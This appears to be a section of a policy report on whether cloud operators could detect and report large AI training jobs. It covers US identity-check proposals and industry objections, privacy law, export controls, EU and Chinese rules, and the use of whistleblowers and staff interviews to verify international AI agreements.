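Several associations replied that their members didn't have the information the government wanted. USCBC, which represents American companies doing business in China, wrote that cloud providers generally can't see their customers' workloads and so can't judge what a model can do. In a joint letter published by CCIA (2024), eleven associations said that providers don't readily have information about customers' training or cybersecurity practices. BSA went further, saying that providers lack the technical ability to distinguish between customers' purposes for using large amounts of computing.

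Heim and colleagues argued nearly the opposite that spring. In their view, providers' existing records are mostly enough to estimate how much computing a job has used and whether it is training, but not to learn finer details such as what data the customer used.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because the report would have contained several kinds of information. The right-hand column below is inferred from the comments and from the findings on operators' records in earlier sections.

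| What the report had to contain | Would the operator have it? |
|---|---|
| Customer's name, address and means of payment | Yes, unless a reseller stands in between |
| Beneficial owners | Often not for small accounts, more likely after a credit check |
| Internet addresses used to manage the account, with times | Usually |
| Estimated number of operations | A rough upper limit, from machine-hours |
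| Start and end dates of the training run | Dates of the lease, but the run's dates only from the customer or from monitoring |
| Training practices | Mostly only from the customer |
| How the customer protects the finished model | Only from the customer |
| Thefts of the customer's models or code in the past four years | Only from the customer |

The associations are right about the last three rows. An operator could report what a customer told it, but could do little to check it. Heim and colleagues have the stronger argument about the amount of computing and whether the job is training. The network software at Platform-X and Alibaba, and the 2026 experiments with GPU readings, make BSA's statement look too strong. However, BSA made it before those results appeared, and most of the tests involved cooperative customers.

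The comments also show that cloud companies watch their customers fairly closely for other reasons. i2Coalition argued that its members already fight abuse, quoting an earlier description of automated systems that analyse metadata and compare an account's usage with its past behaviour. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) says that leading providers use "blackbox monitoring", which generally means watching a system from outside. An operator can do all this without reading customer content, so the associations weren't contradicting themselves.

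All of these groups wanted to avoid a costly rule, and some of their objections apply mainly to small customers. i2Coalition warned that identity checks could take a smaller company a year of engineering work and more than $1 million. Its claim that providers rarely, if ever, ask about beneficial owners is plausible for someone renting a web server, but much less so for a customer signing a $165 million contract.

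CCIA predicted that attackers would get past the checks with stolen identities. That worked for Ho Jun Jia on an ordinary AWS account, but it would be much harder for a customer seeking a whole cluster. USCBC made the stronger objection that state-backed groups can put forward a real company that has a believable purpose.

### A law against telling the government

The most serious objection was legal. The Stored Communications Act, a US privacy law from 1986, generally forbids cloud companies to give customer records to a government agency unless the agency goes through a legal process. BSA set out three levels:

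- A subpoena can obtain basic details such as the customer's name, address and means of payment.
- A court order can obtain other records that don't reveal the content of communications.
- A warrant can obtain the content itself.

The digital-rights group CDT (2024) also argued that the proposal ignored these requirements. The requirements have exceptions, including the customer's consent and emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. An operator could write consent into its contracts, but a customer with something to hide might then rent from another operator.

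Even without the rule, the act could discourage an American operator from voluntarily telling the government about a suspicious training job. Unless an exception applied, the operator's lawyers would probably advise it to wait for a subpoena or court order, and the government would need some reason to seek one. BSA notes that the act lets providers disclose records other than content to anyone who isn't a government body. The operator could therefore have more legal freedom to tell a journalist than to tell the Commerce Department, although its contract with the customer would normally forbid both.

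To avoid this problem, BSA suggested that foreign customers using more than a set amount of computing, such as 10^26 operations, report themselves, and that the operator only check that they had done so. The operator would then need to know only the size of the reservation, not what the customer was training. A customer could still avoid the check by splitting its work between operators, and a complicit operator could skip it.

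### After January 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the order behind the AI reports, on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had issued a final rule. The revocation didn't affect the January 2021 order on identity checks, which Trump had signed in his first term.

The revocation also undercut a second proposal, from September 2024, that would have covered American companies. Under that plan, anyone with a sufficiently powerful computing cluster would have told the department about it, even without a foreign customer. The threshold was a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations a second, on a network faster than 300 gigabits a second:

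10^20 ÷ (989 × 10^12) ≈ 101,000 H100s

A cluster of 38,000 H100s would have fallen well below this threshold. The developer would have had a separate duty to report a training run of more than 10^26 operations. Neither duty would have worked if the operator and the developer both lied, but a false report to the government can be a crime, and some staff would know the report was false.

In May 2025 the Bureau issued guidance under its existing export-control powers. It warned that companies may need a licence if they know that a foreign cloud provider will use advanced chips to train models for a customer based in China or certain other countries, and that the models will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. It also listed warning signs for sellers, such as a buyer with no record of buying advanced chips before October 2022, or a data centre whose operator can't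 show that it has enough power and cooling to run them. The guidance gives operators a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't require regular reports on large jobs. The government hears about a customer only if the company applies for a licence or decides to disclose a problem.

US export controls mainly cover the movement of chips, which leaves a gap when a foreign customer uses chips that stay in an American data centre. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control this remote use, but it wouldn't by itself require operators to report large training jobs. The House of Representatives passed one version in 2024, which lapsed at the end of that Congress, and another in January 2026, which then went to the Senate.

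In the European Union, the developer has the duty to report. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 operations in training, or of learning that they will. Llama 3 405B used nearly four times that many. The act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, so a secret state project could fall outside it.

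China regulates AI services more than AI training. Its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public and exempt organizations that develop a model without offering it to the public. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to help the police and state-security agencies when asked. A Chinese agency could therefore ask the operator about a job and get answers, but these rules don't require the operator to report a job just because it is large.

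### Who would know about a hidden job

These duties would do little against an operator willing to break the law or a government training the model itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers how one country could check whether another was keeping an agreement about large-scale AI. Three of its six methods rely on equipment in or near the chips, and the other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

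They list the people likely to know about two kinds of violation by a country: hiding some of the work on a cluster it has declared, and hiding a whole cluster.

| Who might know | Hidden work on a declared cluster | Hidden cluster |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers and engineers on the hidden job, or on another job changed to disguise it | Yes | Yes |
| Officials and managers who order or coordinate it | Yes | Yes |
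| Staff who defeat the other checks | Yes | Yes |
| Staff who oversee or manage the cluster | Yes | Not listed |
| Staff who design and set up the cluster | Not listed | Yes |
| Construction, maintenance and security staff | Not listed | Yes |
| Suppliers of chips, energy and other equipment | Not listed | Yes |
| Finance, procurement and legal staff | Not listed | Yes |

Fewer staff would be useful witnesses on a declared cluster, because its existence isn't a secret. A purchasing manager who ordered 38,000 accelerators can reveal a hidden cluster, but would have nothing new to report about a declared one. The same is largely true of a technician who only replaces broken GPUs. On a declared cluster, the most useful witnesses among the operator's staff would probably be the network and reliability engineers, who can see which machines work together.

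Baker and colleagues also counted the people credited with developing several well-known models. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably leave out many people at the operator, such as data-centre maintenance staff, and GPT-4's list excludes Microsoft staff. But the companies had no reason to keep their teams small, so a secret project might manage with far fewer people. Baker and colleagues expect AI to take over some of the engineering, which would further reduce the number of witnesses.

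### How the interviews would work

An employee doesn't have to know about a violation to help uncover one. Under the proposal by Baker and colleagues, the operator or developer would first declare what its machines were doing. The inspectors would then check the declaration with the staff:

1. The company regularly sends relevant employees to a nearby building that the inspectors control. Everyone stays for the same length of time, so a long visit doesn't give away a whistleblower.
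2. Each employee reads the parts of the declaration that concern their own work. Representatives of both sides supervise, but neither can see the screen.
3. The inspectors use a digital fingerprint of the file to check that the company has made the same claims elsewhere.
4. The employee says whether the declaration is accurate, or answers questions from a list that both sides have agreed on.

For example, suppose an operator declares that a cluster is running 300 separate scientific jobs. A network engineer who has spent a month finding slow links for a single job running across all the machines would know that this was false, but might not have suspected that anyone was hiding anything.

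Interviewing every employee would be practical at a company the size of CoreWeave. Five inspectors holding half-hour interviews could speak to all of its roughly 2,200 employees in about five and a half weeks. AWS has around 100,000 employees, so inspectors would have to choose whom to interview. A company could send the wrong people to these interviews. To guard against this, Baker and colleagues suggest checking employees' publications and testing whether they have the knowledge their job requires.

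Baker and colleagues point out that whistleblowers don't require new or complex technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* similarly describes whistleblower programmes and interviews as well precedented and likely to be effective for many kinds of claim. Most of the other methods it covers need years of research first, so these have an advantage if two governments want an agreement soon. But a government would have to let foreign inspectors question its engineers, and that may be harder to secure than a new kind of chip.

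### Fragments, fear and cover stories

The success of any such programme depends on how many people know about a job and how willing each is to report it. The table gives the chance that at least one person reports a job within a year, assuming everyone decides independently.

| People who know | 1% chance that each reports it | 0.1% chance that each reports it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
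| 300 | 95% | 26% |

With 300 people, a tenfold drop in willingness to report cuts the chance of discovery from near certainty to one in four. People also don't decide independently. If an operator picks its staff for loyalty and watches all of them, those precautions affect everyone, and the true chance of discovery could be lower than any figure in the table.

Dividing up the work reduces the number of people who understand it. Baker and colleagues respond that inspectors can compare each person's part of the work with a declaration, which works well when the declaration is detailed. If it only says "scientific computing", many parts will be consistent with it. Without an agreement there is no declaration, and employees have to realize on their own that something is wrong.

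A more ordinary problem is that staff may fear reprisal. The regular visits are meant to help, because an employee under surveillance can't safely send a message but can attend an appointment that everyone has to keep. Baker and colleagues also suggest financial rewards and asylum. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting fines and awarded about $600 million in 2023. That is good evidence that money encourages people to report fraud. Exposing your own government's secret programme is different, because you might have to leave the country to collect the reward. Rewards can also attract false accusations, so Baker and colleagues would consider paying only when inspectors can independently confirm the claim.

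A good cover story may be the hardest of these problems to solve. Engineers who believe they are supporting a weather model will say so in an interview, and a lie detector wouldn't help because they aren't lying. Comparing their accounts could expose the story if details conflict. The inspectors could also ask about things a weather model wouldn't need, such as frequent checkpoints of a size typical of language models. But the operator can prepare for this by giving everyone outside a small group the same plausible explanation.

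Tens of thousands of people worked at the Tennessee plants of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Most of them didn't learn what they were making until the US used the bomb. But several people in the much smaller group who understood the work, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed information to the Soviet Union. A secret training job might leak in the same way, through one well-informed researcher.

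Baker and colleagues concede that a determined government might divide the work so well, and choose such loyal people, that every accomplice would lie. They therefore treat witnesses as one layer among several. To defeat the technical checks, someone has to tamper with a power meter or a chip, and anyone who does is another possible witness.

### Which staff the law protects

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, contains the best-known US protection for AI whistleblowers. It forbids frontier developers, meaning those that train models with more than 10^26 operations, from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

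That definition excludes most of the people described in the earlier sections. A reliability engineer at CoreWeave doesn't work for the developer, so these provisions wouldn't protect them if they reported a customer's job. An operator that trains the model itself counts as the developer, but its technicians and capacity planners would still not normally be responsible for safety incidents.

California's general whistleblower law covers workers in every industry, but it protects only reports of suspected law-breaking. Training a very large model is legal in itself, so an engineer who reported only that a customer seemed to be training one would have a weak claim to protection, unless they also had reason to suspect a breach of export controls or some other law. Requiring operators to report such training would help even if they sometimes ignored the requirement, because staff could then disclose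 the failure to report as a violation.

European law gives a cloud company's staff broader protection. The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects workers who report breaches at their own employer or at other organizations they deal with through work, and it includes people who work for contractors and suppliers. Since August 2026 it has expressly applied to breaches of the AI Act, so a data-centre engineer could report a customer that had failed to notify the Commission. But the directive doesn't override national rules on classified information, and a state project would almost certainly use those rules.

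### Cloud regions run by cleared staff

American cloud companies already keep some of their customers' work secret, legally and on a large scale. AWS opened a cloud region for Top Secret work in 2014, initially for the Central Intelligence Agency, and another for Secret work in 2017. Microsoft offers similar services. These regions have no connection to the public internet, and US citizens with security clearances run them. Ordinary employees of the same company can't log in to them or enter the buildings.

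Such regions could soon be big enough for a large training job. In November 2025 Amazon announced plans to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI and supercomputing capacity for the US government, divided between its Top Secret and Secret regions and GovCloud, a region for sensitive but mostly unclassified work. The 38,000-chip job from earlier sections needs about 53 megawatts, or 4% of that, so it would no longer stand out by its power use alone. Nothing in the announcement suggests that anyone plans to train a secret model there.

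The cleared staff could know as much as their counterparts at any other cloud company. People outside the region could still notice the construction, the power supply and the orders for chips, but would probably assume these were for ordinary classified work.

An employee with a security clearance who saw wrongdoing could report it to the intelligence committees in Congress or to an inspector general, an official who investigates misconduct within the government. US law offers some protection against reprisals for using these channels. Giving classified information about the wrongdoing to a newspaper or a foreign government would usually be a crime. If the project was lawful, the employee might have no wrongdoing to report.

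Staff can therefore legally report the job only to the government that ordered it. Another country would learn about it only if that government agreed to let its cleared staff answer questions, or if a spy recruited one of them. Background checks and monitoring of cleared staff exist largely to prevent such recruitment.
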